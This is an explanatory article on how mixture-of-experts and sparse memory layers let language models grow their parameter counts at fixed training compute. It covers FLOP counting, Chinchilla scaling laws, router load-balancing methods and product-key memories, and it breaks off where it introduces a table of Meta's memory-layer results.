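# Mixture-of-experts and sparse memory layers: growing parameter counts at fixed compute, and the effect on AI forecasts

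## What are parameters and compute, and why do they grow together in a dense transformer?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one small piece at a time. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers it stores, which training adjusts to improve the predictions. Its compute is the arithmetic needed to train or run the network, which researchers count in FLOPs (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication). A dense model uses all of its parameters on every piece of text, so doubling the parameters roughly doubles the arithmetic per piece.

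Mixture-of-experts models and models with sparse memory layers weaken the link between parameter count and compute. They store many parameters but use only a small share of them at any moment, so the parameter count can rise tenfold while the amount of arithmetic hardly changes. This helps developers but makes AI progress harder to forecast, since forecasters often have to estimate a model's training compute from the few figures its developer publishes. Both designs change the component that holds most of the parameters in an ordinary dense transformer.

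### Counting the weights in one layer

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. An embedding table turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. The vectors pass through a stack of layers with the same structure. After the last layer, a final matrix turns each vector into a probability for every possible next token.

Each layer has two parts. Attention mixes information between tokens: for each token it computes a set of weightings over the earlier tokens and adds up their vectors in those proportions. The feed-forward network (FFN) then processes every token separately. In its plain form it is two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them:

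FFN(x) = φ(x W₁) W₂

Here x is the token's vector. W₁ maps it to a longer vector, φ applies a simple function to each entry (replacing negative numbers with zero, for instance), and W₂ maps the result back to the original length. Without φ, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix, and the extra length would have no benefit.

The FFN in a transformer layer is commonly four times as wide as the layer itself, so a layer of width 4,096 would have an FFN width of 16,384. Attention in this layer uses four square matrices, three that prepare the vectors for comparison and mixing and one that processes the output. Each has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, for a total of about 67 million parameters. The FFN's matrices, W₁ and W₂, have 4,096 × 16,384 entries each, or about 134 million together. The layer therefore has about 201 million parameters, two thirds of them in the FFN. *Scaling Laws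 for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the general formula for layers with these proportions as 12 × width² parameters per layer.

Many newer models use a gated FFN, which has three matrices instead of two. JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* counts the FFN this way. At the same widths, the third matrix raises the FFN's share of each layer's parameters from two thirds to three quarters.

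The embedding table adds one row of parameters per vocabulary entry. With the 50,257-token vocabulary that Kaplan and colleagues used, a model of width 4,096 would have 206 million embedding parameters, about as many as one transformer layer has. Embeddings can be a significant share of a small model's parameters, but they are a very small share in a model with eighty layers.

### From weights to arithmetic

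When a token's vector passes through a matrix, the hardware multiplies each weight by one entry of the vector and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two FLOPs per weight. A forward pass, the computation that produces a prediction, therefore takes about 2N FLOPs per token in a model with N parameters. The layer above takes 403 million FLOPs per token.

Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change to reduce the error. For every matrix it involves two further multiplications of the same size as the forward one. One produces the correction for the weights themselves, and the other carries the error signal back to the layer below. The backward pass thus costs about 4N FLOPs per token, and the whole training step about 6N. Over D training tokens the total is

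C ≈ 6ND

Doubling the width of a dense model quadruples the weights in its matrices. It also quadruples the arithmetic, because every token uses every matrix. The input embedding table is an exception. Each token reads only one row of it, so the table can grow without adding arithmetic at the input.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) tested the 6ND approximation in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* by counting the operations one by one for six models with between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters. Their totals were between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND, which is close enough for nearly any forecasting purpose.

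Those models processed short stretches of text, though. Attention compares each token with earlier tokens, and these comparisons involve no weights, so their cost depends on the length of the context (the text the model takes in at once) and N does not capture it. Kaplan and colleagues left the cost out because their contexts were mostly 1,024 tokens long, and it stays small as long as the width is much larger than a twelfth of the context length. Counted as Hoffmann and colleagues count it, the context-dependent work in the example layer is 4 × context × width per token:

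| Context length (tokens) | Context-dependent FLOPs per token | Relative to the layer's weight arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 34 million | 8% |
| 24,576 | 403 million | 100% |
| 131,072 | 2.1 billion | 533% |

Kaplan and colleagues' expression gives half as much, which is about the compute a program would use if it skipped comparisons with later tokens, which a text predictor must not make anyway. On either count, 6ND is well below the compute needed to train on very long documents, so JAX gives the rule only for shorter contexts.

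The formula also counts only the arithmetic the model needs. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so an estimate based on hardware has to correct for this. *Estimation*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training runs, gives the example of 2,500 chip-days on a processor with a peak of 125 trillion FLOPs per second. At an assumed utilisation of 30%, the run comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Where a developer discloses both the chips and the model size, C can be estimated both ways and the results compared.

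### What the compute buys

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. The pretraining loss measures the model's average error. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over all tokens, so lower is better. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 14%, on the right token. The loss depends on the text and on how it is split into tokens, so losses from different set-ups can't be compared directly.

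Loss falls in a regular way as models grow. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 dense models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and described the results with a formula that has become the standard dense scaling law:

L(N, D) = a/N^α + b/D^β + e

The constant e is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The term a/N^α is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and b/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite number of tokens. Both terms shrink as N and D grow, with diminishing returns.

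Because C ≈ 6ND, a fixed compute budget C allows D ≈ C/(6N) training tokens, so a model with more parameters must train on fewer tokens. The table shows this tradeoff for a budget of 5.88 × 10²³ FLOPs. Its coefficients come from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which refitted the formula to the original results (a = 482.01, α = 0.3478, b = 2085.43, β = 0.3658, e = 1.8172).

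| Parameters | Training tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 9.8 trillion | 0.160 | 0.037 | 2.014 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 280 billion | 350 billion | 0.050 | 0.125 | 1.992 |
| 1 trillion | 98 billion | 0.032 | 0.199 | 2.048 |

On this budget, a dense model with a trillion parameters would do worse than one with ten billion, because it would get too little training to use its capacity.

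Substituting D = C/(6N) into the loss and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the condition for the best split, α·a/N^α = β·b/D^β. Because the two exponents are nearly equal, the loss is lowest where the two penalties are about the same size. Under these coefficients, that happens at about 73 billion parameters. Researchers call a model compute-optimal when it has the lowest loss for its training FLOPs. The near-equal exponents also imply that N and D should both grow roughly as the square root of C, so ten times the compute calls for a little over three times the parameters and about three times the tokens.

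Hoffmann and colleagues tested the prediction at full scale. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The team used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher on nearly every evaluation. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. The team acknowledged that this was a single pair of large runs, and that there were signs the best model size may grow more slowly at high compute budgets than a pure power law implies.

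Kaplan and colleagues had earlier recommended using ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how training steps shrink over a run. Kaplan's team used the same schedule length for all runs, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. Part of the gap also arose because Kaplan's parameter count, N, leaves out the embedding parameters, while Chinchilla's includes them, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains.

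The Chinchilla law's published coefficients implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, but the model was trained with 20, and the paper's two other methods also gave 20. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 data points from a published figure and found that the fitting program had stopped too early, which caused the mismatch, and that rounding had made it worse. Their corrected fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter.

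Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, then found that the parameter counts in the original paper differ from those given by the standard formula by up to 15.2%. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter also holds despite this discrepancy. But an error that adds or removes the same number of parameters from every model, as leaving out an embedding table can do, makes the best ratio change with scale. The question of which parameters to count in N therefore predates the current wave of sparse models, and careful researchers have already got it wrong once.

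A ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is also no guide to what companies train. It minimises training loss for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that developers deliberately trained far above this ratio to get something small and cheap to run. An outsider who knows N therefore can't use the ratio to work out D.

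### Splitting N in two

Suppose now that the example layer has eight FFNs of the same size in place of one, and that each token uses only one of them, which a small learned function called a router selects. The layer's parameters then need two counts:

- Total parameters, N, are all the weights the model stores. For this layer they come to 67 million in attention plus eight times 134 million, or 1.14 billion.
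- Active parameters, Nₐ, are the weights that process one token. Here they are still 201 million, as in the dense layer.

The activation ratio is active parameters divided by total parameters, about 18% in this case. Sparsity is one minus the activation ratio, about 82%. Some studies count experts (the alternative FFNs) instead of parameters. Seven of the eight experts are idle for any given token, so the same layer has a sparsity of 87.5% by that measure. The two sparsity figures differ because every token uses all of the attention weights.

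An idle weight takes part in no multiplication, forward or backward, so it adds nothing to the arithmetic for that token. The derivation of 6ND goes through as before once N counts only the weights in use:

C ≈ 6NₐD

*Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared this expression with a fuller count of the compute in mixture-of-experts models, including attention over a context of 2,048 tokens. The ratio of the two stayed close to one at every sparsity tested, and was even closer in larger models. The router adds negligible compute as long as the number of experts is small relative to the model's width. Epoch AI likewise tells people estimating compute from a model's architecture to count only the active experts. Using the example layer's total parameters in the dense formula would overstate its compute by a factor of 5.7.

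With sixteen FFNs instead of eight, the layer would hold 2.2 billion parameters, but each token would still use 201 million. The compute formula no longer depends on total parameters, so a designer can set them almost freely. The loss formula is harder to adapt because its N represents both the weights a model stores and the weights it uses for each token. These are the same in a dense model, so dense experiments can't separate their effects. Separating them requires training runs that vary the two independently, and scaling laws with a term for sparsity.

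## How does a mixture-of-experts layer add parameters without adding arithmetic?

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer can gain parameters with almost no extra arithmetic because each token uses only the few experts that the router selects. Keeping all the experts in use is difficult because an unconstrained router tends to send most tokens to a handful of them.

### One token's path through the layer

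The router is a matrix with one row of weights per expert. For a token with vector x, it multiplies row rᵢ by x and converts the result into a score for expert i. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, use the sigmoid function σ for this, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1:

sᵢ = σ(rᵢ · x)

The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores (top-k selection) and divides each of their scores by the total, so that the resulting weights add up to one:

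gᵢ = sᵢ / Σ sⱼ, summing over the k chosen experts

The chosen experts then process x, each with its own matrices, and the layer adds their weighted outputs to the vector it started with:

y = x + Σ gᵢ FFNᵢ(x)

The x at the front is the residual connection, which adds the layer's result to its input instead of replacing it. Attention and dense FFN layers have one too.

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, and k is 2. Experts 1 and 2 run, with weights of 0.8/1.4 = 0.57 and 0.6/1.4 = 0.43. Experts 3 and 4 do no arithmetic for this token.

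Training can't adjust the router through the selection step, because a tiny change in a score usually leaves the same experts selected. The router learns through the weights gᵢ instead. If more weight on an expert would have reduced the prediction error, training raises that expert's score for similar tokens. When k = 1, the single selected score is divided by itself, so the weight is always 1 and can't train the router. Designs with one expert per token therefore multiply the expert's output by the undivided score.

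Now take the example layer from the previous section, with a width of 4,096 and an FFN of 134 million parameters, and give it 64 experts of that size with one active per token:

| | Dense layer | 64 experts, one active |
|---|---|---|
| FFN parameters | 134 million | 8.59 billion |
| Router parameters | none | 262,144 |
| Attention parameters | 67 million | 67 million |
| Active parameters | 201 million | 202 million |
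| FFN FLOPs per token (forward) | 268 million | 268 million |
| Router FLOPs per token (forward) | none | 0.5 million |

The layer stores 43 times as many parameters as before and does about 0.1% more weight arithmetic. The router's arithmetic grows with the number of experts, but it would reach 1% of the expert's arithmetic only with 328 experts.

However, each expert gets much less training than a dense FFN would. If the router spreads tokens evenly, each expert trains on one token in 64. With Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens, that would be about 22 billion per expert.

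### From 1991 to the transformer

Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton introduced the idea in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991). They trained several small networks alongside a gating network that set how much weight each one received on a given example, and each small network came to specialize in some of the examples. They wanted to stop different parts of a task from interfering with each other. The method saved no computation, because every network still ran on every training example.

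Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues made the mixture sparse in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017). Their layer ran only the top few experts for each example, so the parameter count could grow without a matching rise in computation per example. They placed it between the layers of a recurrent network, the standard language model of the time, and built versions with up to 137 billion parameters.

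Lepikhin and colleagues brought the method to the transformer in *GShard* (2020). They replaced every second FFN with an MoE layer, sent each token to at most two experts, and spread the experts over as many as 2,048 chips to train a translation model with 600 billion parameters. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer simplified the routing in *Switch Transformer* (2021), which worked with one expert per token, although researchers had assumed that a router needed to compare at least two active experts. The largest Switch Transformer had about 1.6 trillion parameters.

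### Why routers collapse

Only the experts chosen for a token learn from it. At the start of training the router's scores are close to random, so some experts get more tokens than others by chance. Those experts improve faster, so the router scores them higher and sends them still more tokens. If nothing interrupts this loop, a few experts end up processing most of the tokens, and the others' weights stay close to their random starting values. A layer with 64 experts that has collapsed in this way still stores 8.6 billion FFN parameters, but most of them contribute nothing, so its parameter count is a poor guide to what the model can do.

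Milder imbalance also slows computation. In large models the experts sit on different chips, and the other chips have to wait for the one with the busiest expert. An expert with far too many tokens can also exhaust its chip's memory. To prevent this, Shazeer and colleagues started their networks with nearly equal loads, because their balancing method took some time to work.

The usual measure of imbalance is MaxVio, short for maximal violation. It compares the busiest expert's load with the average:

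MaxVio = (largest load − average load) / average load

A value of 0 means perfect balance, and a value of 1 means the busiest expert handles twice its fair share. In a layer that uses 4 of 256 experts, the worst possible value is 63, when every token selects the same expert.

### Penalties and capacity limits

The oldest remedy for imbalance in sparse models is an auxiliary loss, a penalty for uneven loads added to the training objective. Loads are counts, so they have no useful gradient. Shazeer and colleagues therefore added random noise to the router's scores. The probability that an expert is in the top k then changes smoothly with its score, so they could penalise uneven expected loads. In models trained with a larger penalty, the most overloaded expert had less work.

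The GShard version, which is now more common, needs no noise:

auxiliary loss = c × Σ Fᵢ Pᵢ

Here Fᵢ is the share of tokens' choices that went to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability the router assigned to that expert, and c sets the strength of the penalty. Training treats Fᵢ as a constant and reduces the loss by lowering Pᵢ, most strongly for the busiest experts. If four experts have shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, with matching probabilities, the sum of FᵢPᵢ is 0.52. With an even split, it is 0.25.

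Choosing c is difficult. According to the survey *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a large value makes the model worse, while a small one leaves training unstable and experts underused. The penalty pushes the router towards even loads whether or not an even split gives the best predictions. In *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts*, Neitemeier, Li and colleagues (2026) add that the penalty can fall while the actual loads stay the same, because it works on probabilities, which can shift without changing which experts make the top k.

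A penalty also can't guarantee that a batch fits in memory. The GShard and Switch Transformer teams therefore gave each expert a fixed number of slots:

capacity = capacity factor × tokens × k / number of experts

With 4,096 tokens, 64 experts and k = 1, each expert receives 64 tokens on average. A capacity factor of 1.25 gives each expert 80 slots. If the router sends 100 tokens to one expert, that expert processes 80 and drops the other 20, which pass through the residual connection unchanged, as if the layer had no FFN. A higher capacity factor drops fewer tokens but leaves more slots empty. Chips typically do the arithmetic for empty slots too, so the active parameter count only approximates the actual computation.

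### Adjusting the choice with a bias

Wang and colleagues proposed a method in 2024 that leaves the training objective alone, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, adopted it for its DeepSeek-V3 model. Each expert has a bias bᵢ, which the layer adds to the expert's score when it selects the top k. After every training step, a simple rule updates the biases:

- if expert i had fewer tokens than average, raise bᵢ by a fixed step γ
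- if it had more, lower bᵢ by γ

The bias affects only which experts are selected, and the weights gᵢ still come from the original scores. In the earlier example with four experts, a bias of 0.15 on expert 3 raises its selection score from 0.5 to 0.65, above expert 2's 0.6. Experts 1 and 3 now run, with weights of 0.8/1.3 = 0.62 and 0.5/1.3 = 0.38. The method adds no gradient that competes with the prediction task.

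The step size still has to be tuned. Jianlin Su (2026) notes in the blog series *MoE World Tour* that the recommended step of 0.001 suits sigmoid scores and needs retuning for any other kind. A constant step can also fail in layers with unusual score distributions. According to Su, this often happens in very large models, in models with many experts, and in the first few layers, which is one reason developers make those layers dense.

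### The collapse of Trinity Large's experts

Arcee AI, a US start-up, had this problem with Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion parameters. Each of its MoE layers has 256 experts, and the router chooses four for each token. Sirovatka and colleagues report that in the first few training runs, the loss initially fell normally and the loads looked roughly balanced, but then the routing drifted. MaxVio held steady for a while, then suddenly climbed as experts collapsed, and both the loss and the evaluation scores stopped improving.

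The team tried a lower learning rate and two changes to the normalisation layers, which keep the size of the vectors under control. Each change helped for a time, and then the collapse came back. With little time left on their cluster, they made six changes at once:

- a new rule for updating the biases, SMEBU (soft-clamped momentum expert bias updates)
- higher-precision arithmetic in place of an 8-bit format
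- a penalty on large output values, the z-loss
- a small auxiliary loss for balance within each sequence
- six dense layers at the start of the model instead of three
- a mask to stop attention from mixing separate documents in the same training sequence

MaxVio stopped diverging, and the final run went through 17 trillion tokens without a loss spike.

SMEBU replaces the fixed step with one that depends on the size of the error. For an expert with load nᵢ and an average load of n̄, the basic step is

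Δbᵢ = λ × tanh(κ × (n̄ − nᵢ)/n̄)

where tanh is a function that levels off at −1 and 1. Arcee set λ to 0.0005 and κ to 2. An expert with twice the average load has its bias lowered by about 0.00048, while one that is 10% over has it lowered by about 0.0001. The fixed-step rule would move both by the same amount. SMEBU then subtracts the average step across experts and smooths the result over time.

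Sirovatka and colleagues suspected that the fixed step had caused the collapse. A bias that always moves by the full γ keeps jumping from one side of the right value to the other, and the combined size of these jumps grows with the number of experts. They also tried a step proportional to the error with no upper limit, which balanced the loads quickly but made training unstable later.

The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* presents the old balancing rule as the root cause, but Arcee offered this only as a hypothesis and ran no experiments to separate the six changes. One of them, the z-loss, can't have contributed to the initial recovery because a bug left its weight at zero until the team introduced it properly partway through the run. Arcee's two smaller models, Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini, used the fixed-step rule with 8 of 128 experts active and had no loss spikes.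 That fits the idea that the rule stops working well as the number of experts grows, though Trinity Large differed from them in many other ways. Su's observations about large models also fit this idea, but neither source has a controlled test.

### Quantile balancing in Kimi K3

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, goes further, with 16 active experts out of 896. Kimi's announcement of the model (2026) describes its balancing method, quantile balancing, in one sentence. The method allocates experts using the quantiles of the router's scores, which removes both the step-by-step updates and the setting that controls them. Su's post gives the mathematics, and Neitemeier and colleagues cite it as the origin of the method.

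Su treats routing as an assignment problem. There are m tokens and E experts, and token t has a score sₜᵢ for expert i. The goal is to maximise the total score while sending each token to exactly k experts and giving each expert exactly mk/E tokens. This is a linear programme. Apart from ties, its solution sends each token t to the k experts with the highest sₜᵢ + bᵢ, where bᵢ is a bias for expert i that is the same for every token. Balancing a given batch therefore only requires finding these E biases.

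For each token, let τₜ be the (k+1)th highest score with the current biases included. An expert has to beat this cutoff to be among the token's top k. The difference τₜ − sₜᵢ is then the bias that expert i would need to win token t. Since a balanced expert should win a fraction k/E of the tokens, its new bias is the matching quantile of these differences:

bᵢ = the k/E quantile of (τₜ − sₜᵢ) over all tokens t

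Suppose eight tokens are split among four experts, with one expert per token, so each expert should get two. To receive each of the eight tokens, one expert would need biases of −0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.1 respectively. With a bias of zero it gets only the first token, and with any bias between 0.1 and 0.2 it gets exactly two. The method moves the bias into that range in one step, while the fixed-step rule with γ = 0.001 would need over a hundred. The other experts' biases change at the same time, which shifts the biases this expert needs, so in practice balance takes a few steps. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, which summarises Moonshot's technical report, describes an example of the same size in which loads of 4, 3, 1 and 0 become 2, 2, 2 and 2.

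Su recommends that training code choose experts with the old biases and update the biases afterwards. If the update came first, the choice of expert for one token would depend on later tokens in the same batch, and a language model must not use those to predict the next token.

Computing the quantile is harder when a batch has millions of tokens spread over many chips. Su suggests averaging the quantiles of parts of the batch, but this average generally differs from the quantile of the whole batch. According to Neurohive, Moonshot instead keeps a histogram of the differences for each expert and adds up the counts across chips, which gives the overall quantile to within the width of one bin.

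Neitemeier and colleagues at the German company Aleph Alpha found a way to compute the quantile exactly. They compared their version with the averaged one on a model with 7.5 billion parameters and 6 of 256 experts active. After 100 billion tokens, MaxVio over whole batches was 0.74 with exact quantiles and 0.92 with averaged ones, and the exact version had lower prediction error on all six benchmarks they reported. They ran each version only once and left Moonshot's histogram out of the comparison.

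Balance over a whole batch does not ensure balance within the smaller portions that chips process at once. In the same run with exact quantiles, MaxVio within these portions was 5.38, so the busiest expert had more than six times its fair share. A bias can't correct this because it is the same for every portion. The team therefore added a correction to the router's gradients based on each portion's loads. This lowered MaxVio within portions to 3.49, but average prediction error rose by about 3%. In a longer run of 500 billion tokens, a variant of the correction again improved local balance, and average accuracy was slightly higher (48.56%, against 48.25% without it). With one run per setting, differences this small may be noise, so it remains unclear whether tighter local balance reduces quality.

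The evidence for quantile balancing at Kimi K3's scale is also indirect. Moonshot credits stable training to a package that also includes a new optimiser and a new activation function, so, as with Trinity Large, it is hard to tell how much the balancing method contributed. Su reports that the method is especially good at balancing difficult layers but usually has no significant advantage where the fixed-step rule already works.

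### Smaller experts and shared experts

Early MoE transformers used experts that were each as large as the feed-forward network they replaced. freeCodeCamp cites Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, as a clear example, and describes DeepSeekMoE, DeepSeek's 2024 design, as the step to smaller experts.

Granularity is how finely a layer divides its FFN. Splitting each of the example layer's 64 experts into four gives 256 experts, each with a quarter of the inner width. If each token then uses four experts instead of one, the layer still has 8.6 billion FFN parameters and does the same amount of FFN arithmetic. Only the router grows, to about a million weights. But the number of expert combinations for a token rises from 64 to about 175 million (the number of ways to choose 4 from 256), so the layer can match its parameters to the token much more closely.

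Smaller experts add flexibility but use a chip less efficiently, because their matrix multiplications are smaller. To improve throughput, Sirovatka and colleagues chose larger experts for Trinity Large than for their smaller models. Each expert in Trinity Large is a quarter as wide as the FFN in the model's dense layers, compared with a sixth in Trinity Mini and a twelfth in Trinity Nano.

DeepSeekMoE also introduced shared experts, which process every token without going through the router. The reasoning is that all tokens need some of the same processing, such as basic grammar. Without a shared expert, each routed expert (one that the router can choose) would have to learn it separately, which would waste parameters on duplicates. With shared experts the layer's output becomes

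y = x + Σ FFNˢʰᵃʳᵉᵈ(x) + Σ gᵢ FFNᵢ(x)

The table shows how the numbers vary between models. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) gives the figures for OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* gives the number of shared experts in Kimi K3.

| Model | Routed experts per MoE layer | Chosen per token | Share of routed experts in use | Shared experts |
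|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 12.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 9.4% | 2 |
| Trinity Mini | 128 | 8 | 6.3% | 1 |
| Trinity Large | 256 | 4 | 1.6% | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 896 | 16 | 1.8% | 2 |

These percentages count experts, not parameters. Trinity Large's activation ratio is about 3%, twice its share of routed experts in use.

### What the experts learn

Despite the name, nothing in the training objective requires experts to specialise by subject, such as chemistry or law. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports no obvious division by topic; the model routed biology and philosophy papers in much the same way. The patterns that did appear had more to do with form. For instance, indentation in computer code tended to go to the same experts. Muennighoff and colleagues found clearer specialisation in OLMoE, which has more and smaller experts. Some handled mostly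 scientific papers or code, and some handled particular groups of words.

The experts a router uses most often are not necessarily the ones that matter most for a given token. Engmann and colleagues tested this by removing experts from OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen1.5-MoE, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. At each of 200 token positions, they ranked the active experts by a routing or activity statistic, such as how often the router used the expert across the whole text. They then compared how much the next prediction worsened when they removed the top-ranked expert alone and when they removed the bottom-ranked expert alone. Across 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model, none of the statistics reliably identified which of the two experts mattered more.

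Engmann and colleagues also removed up to seven of a token's eight active experts in a single layer of OLMoE. In the early and middle layers they tested, this raised the loss by less than 0.083 on average. In the last layer, the loss rose by 0.155 after only two removals and by 0.431 after seven. They conclude that the earlier layers have a lot of redundancy.

An increase of 0.083 in loss lowers the typical probability of the right token by about 8%, which is tolerable for a single prediction but not small by the standards of pretraining. In the previous section's table, the predicted losses of dense models with 10 billion and 70 billion parameters differed by only 0.04 at the same compute, although losses on different texts are not strictly comparable. The test also removed experts from only one layer at a time, so later layers could make up for some of the damage. It averaged over a few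 hundred positions in Wikipedia articles, which could easily miss an expert that matters only for rare facts.

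## How do sparse memory layers add parameters by lookup?

A sparse memory layer stores a large table of vectors, reads a few of them for each token and adds them up. Like an MoE layer, it leaves many of its parameters unused for any given token, but it selects individual vectors rather than whole feed-forward networks (FFNs). The design builds on the observation that an ordinary FFN is already a kind of table.

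### The FFN as a table of keys and values

Written out one inner unit at a time, the FFN formula φ(x W₁) W₂ becomes

FFN(x) = Σ φ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here kᵢ is column i of W₁, called a key, and vᵢ is row i of W₂, called a value. The product x · kᵢ measures how well the token's vector x matches the key, φ turns the match into a weight, and the layer returns the weighted sum of the values. The example layer has an FFN width of 16,384, so it is a table of 16,384 entries, and it uses all of them for every token.

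*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits the observation to the paper that introduced the transformer. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) examined what a trained model stores in such a table. The researchers sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles and collected the 25 passages that matched each key most strongly. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern in the passages for every key. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as passages ending in "substitutes". In the upper layers, they more often concerned a topic, such as television shows.

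The evidence about the values is weaker. The team converted each value into a prediction of the next token and compared it with the token that followed the key's best-matching passage. In the lower ten layers, the two almost never agreed. In higher layers, they agreed in up to 3.5% of cases, which is still rare but far above chance (0.0004%). The layer also doesn't usually retrieve one stored answer. In at least 68% of examples, its top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual entry.

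For a typical input, between 10% and 50% of the entries had a nonzero weight. The others contributed nothing, but the FFN still had to score every key to compute the weights. A much larger table is therefore practical only if the layer can find the best matches without scoring all the keys.

### Product keys

Suppose the table has 1,048,576 entries. Even with keys shortened to 512 numbers, scoring all of them would take 1.07 billion FLOPs per token, four times the arithmetic of the example FFN. Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019), in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, found a way around this that builds every key out of two halves:

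1. A small matrix turns the token's vector into a query of 512 numbers, which the layer splits into two halves, q₁ and q₂.
2. The layer scores q₁ against 1,024 half-keys aᵢ, and q₂ against another 1,024 half-keys bⱼ.
3. Each pair (i, j) is the address of one entry, so there are 1,024 × 1,024 entries. The score of an entry is q₁ · aᵢ + q₂ · bⱼ.
4. The layer keeps the 32 best half-keys on each side, adds up the scores of their 1,024 combinations, and keeps the 32 best combinations.
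5. It converts those 32 scores into weights that sum to one and returns the weighted sum of the 32 value vectors.

The shortcut finds the same entries as a full search. If aᵢ is not among the best 32 on its side, 32 other half-keys score higher. Pairing each of them with the same bⱼ gives 32 entries that score higher than (i, j), so (i, j) can't be in the top 32. Scoring the half-keys takes about 1.05 million FLOPs, roughly a thousandth as many as the full search.

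Lample and colleagues ran four of these searches side by side, each with its own query and half-keys but with a shared set of values. A token then reads up to 128 vectors. At a width of 4,096, the layer compares with the dense FFN as follows:

| | Dense FFN | Product-key memory, four searches |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 16,384 | 1,048,576 |
| Parameters | 134 million | 4.31 billion |
| Value vectors read per token | 16,384 | up to 128 |
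| Forward FLOPs per token | 268 million | 22 million |

Almost all of the parameters are in the value vectors, and most of the remaining arithmetic goes into forming the queries. Replacing an FFN with this layer adds more than four billion parameters to a model and reduces the arithmetic it does.

Memory entries can go unused, much as experts can. In a small six-layer model with a million entries, Lample and colleagues found that the model used only 25.8% of them on the test text. Normalising the queries across each batch, which spreads them more evenly over the keys, raised this to 80.3% and lowered perplexity, the exponential of the loss, from 19.8 to 18.0. The same model without a memory had a perplexity of 23.0. With normalised queries, a table a quarter of the size reached 19.8, the same as the full table without normalisation.

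In the main experiment, on 28 billion words of news, a 12-layer model with one memory reached a perplexity of 15.6. A 24-layer model of the same width without a memory reached 16.0 and ran at about half the speed. The experiment compared the memory model only with dense models, so it left open whether the extra parameters would have helped more as experts.

### A million one-neuron experts

Xu Owen He of Google DeepMind combined the two designs in *Mixture of A Million Experts* (2024). His layer, PEER (parameter efficient expert retrieval), uses product keys to find entries, but each entry is a tiny expert with a single inner unit:

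eᵢ(x) = φ(uᵢ · x) vᵢ

Each entry in a PEER layer has two vectors, uᵢ and vᵢ, and its contribution depends on a separate comparison with the token. At a width of 4,096, a PEER layer with 1,048,576 entries holds 8.6 billion parameters, the same as the 64-expert layer in the previous section. The two layers also have the same number of inner units, since 64 × 16,384 is 1,048,576. The MoE layer uses one fixed group of 16,384 units, while PEER selects 128 units individually, in any combination.

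He compared the designs at equal training compute, replacing the FFN in one middle layer of each model. With 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the best dense model had a perplexity of 18.31 on held-out web text. The best product-key model reached 17.36, an MoE with 128 full-sized experts 17.12, and PEER 16.45. On the Pile, another collection of text, the product-key model beat the MoE (16.34 against 17.41), and PEER again beat both.

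This is good evidence that selecting small units helps, but the comparison used a coarse kind of MoE that developers have since abandoned. The models were also trained with nearly 30,000 times less compute than Chinchilla.

### Memory layers against mixtures of experts

In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues at Meta (2024) used memory layers at a much larger scale. They replaced three FFNs in a dense model with memory layers that share one lookup table. Their version, Memory+, also multiplies the retrieved vector by a gate computed from the token, which lets the layer scale each part of the result up or down. The scores in the table are for models built on a 1.3-billion-parameter base and trained on a trillion tokens. NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA test factual recall, and PIQA tests common sense about physical objects.

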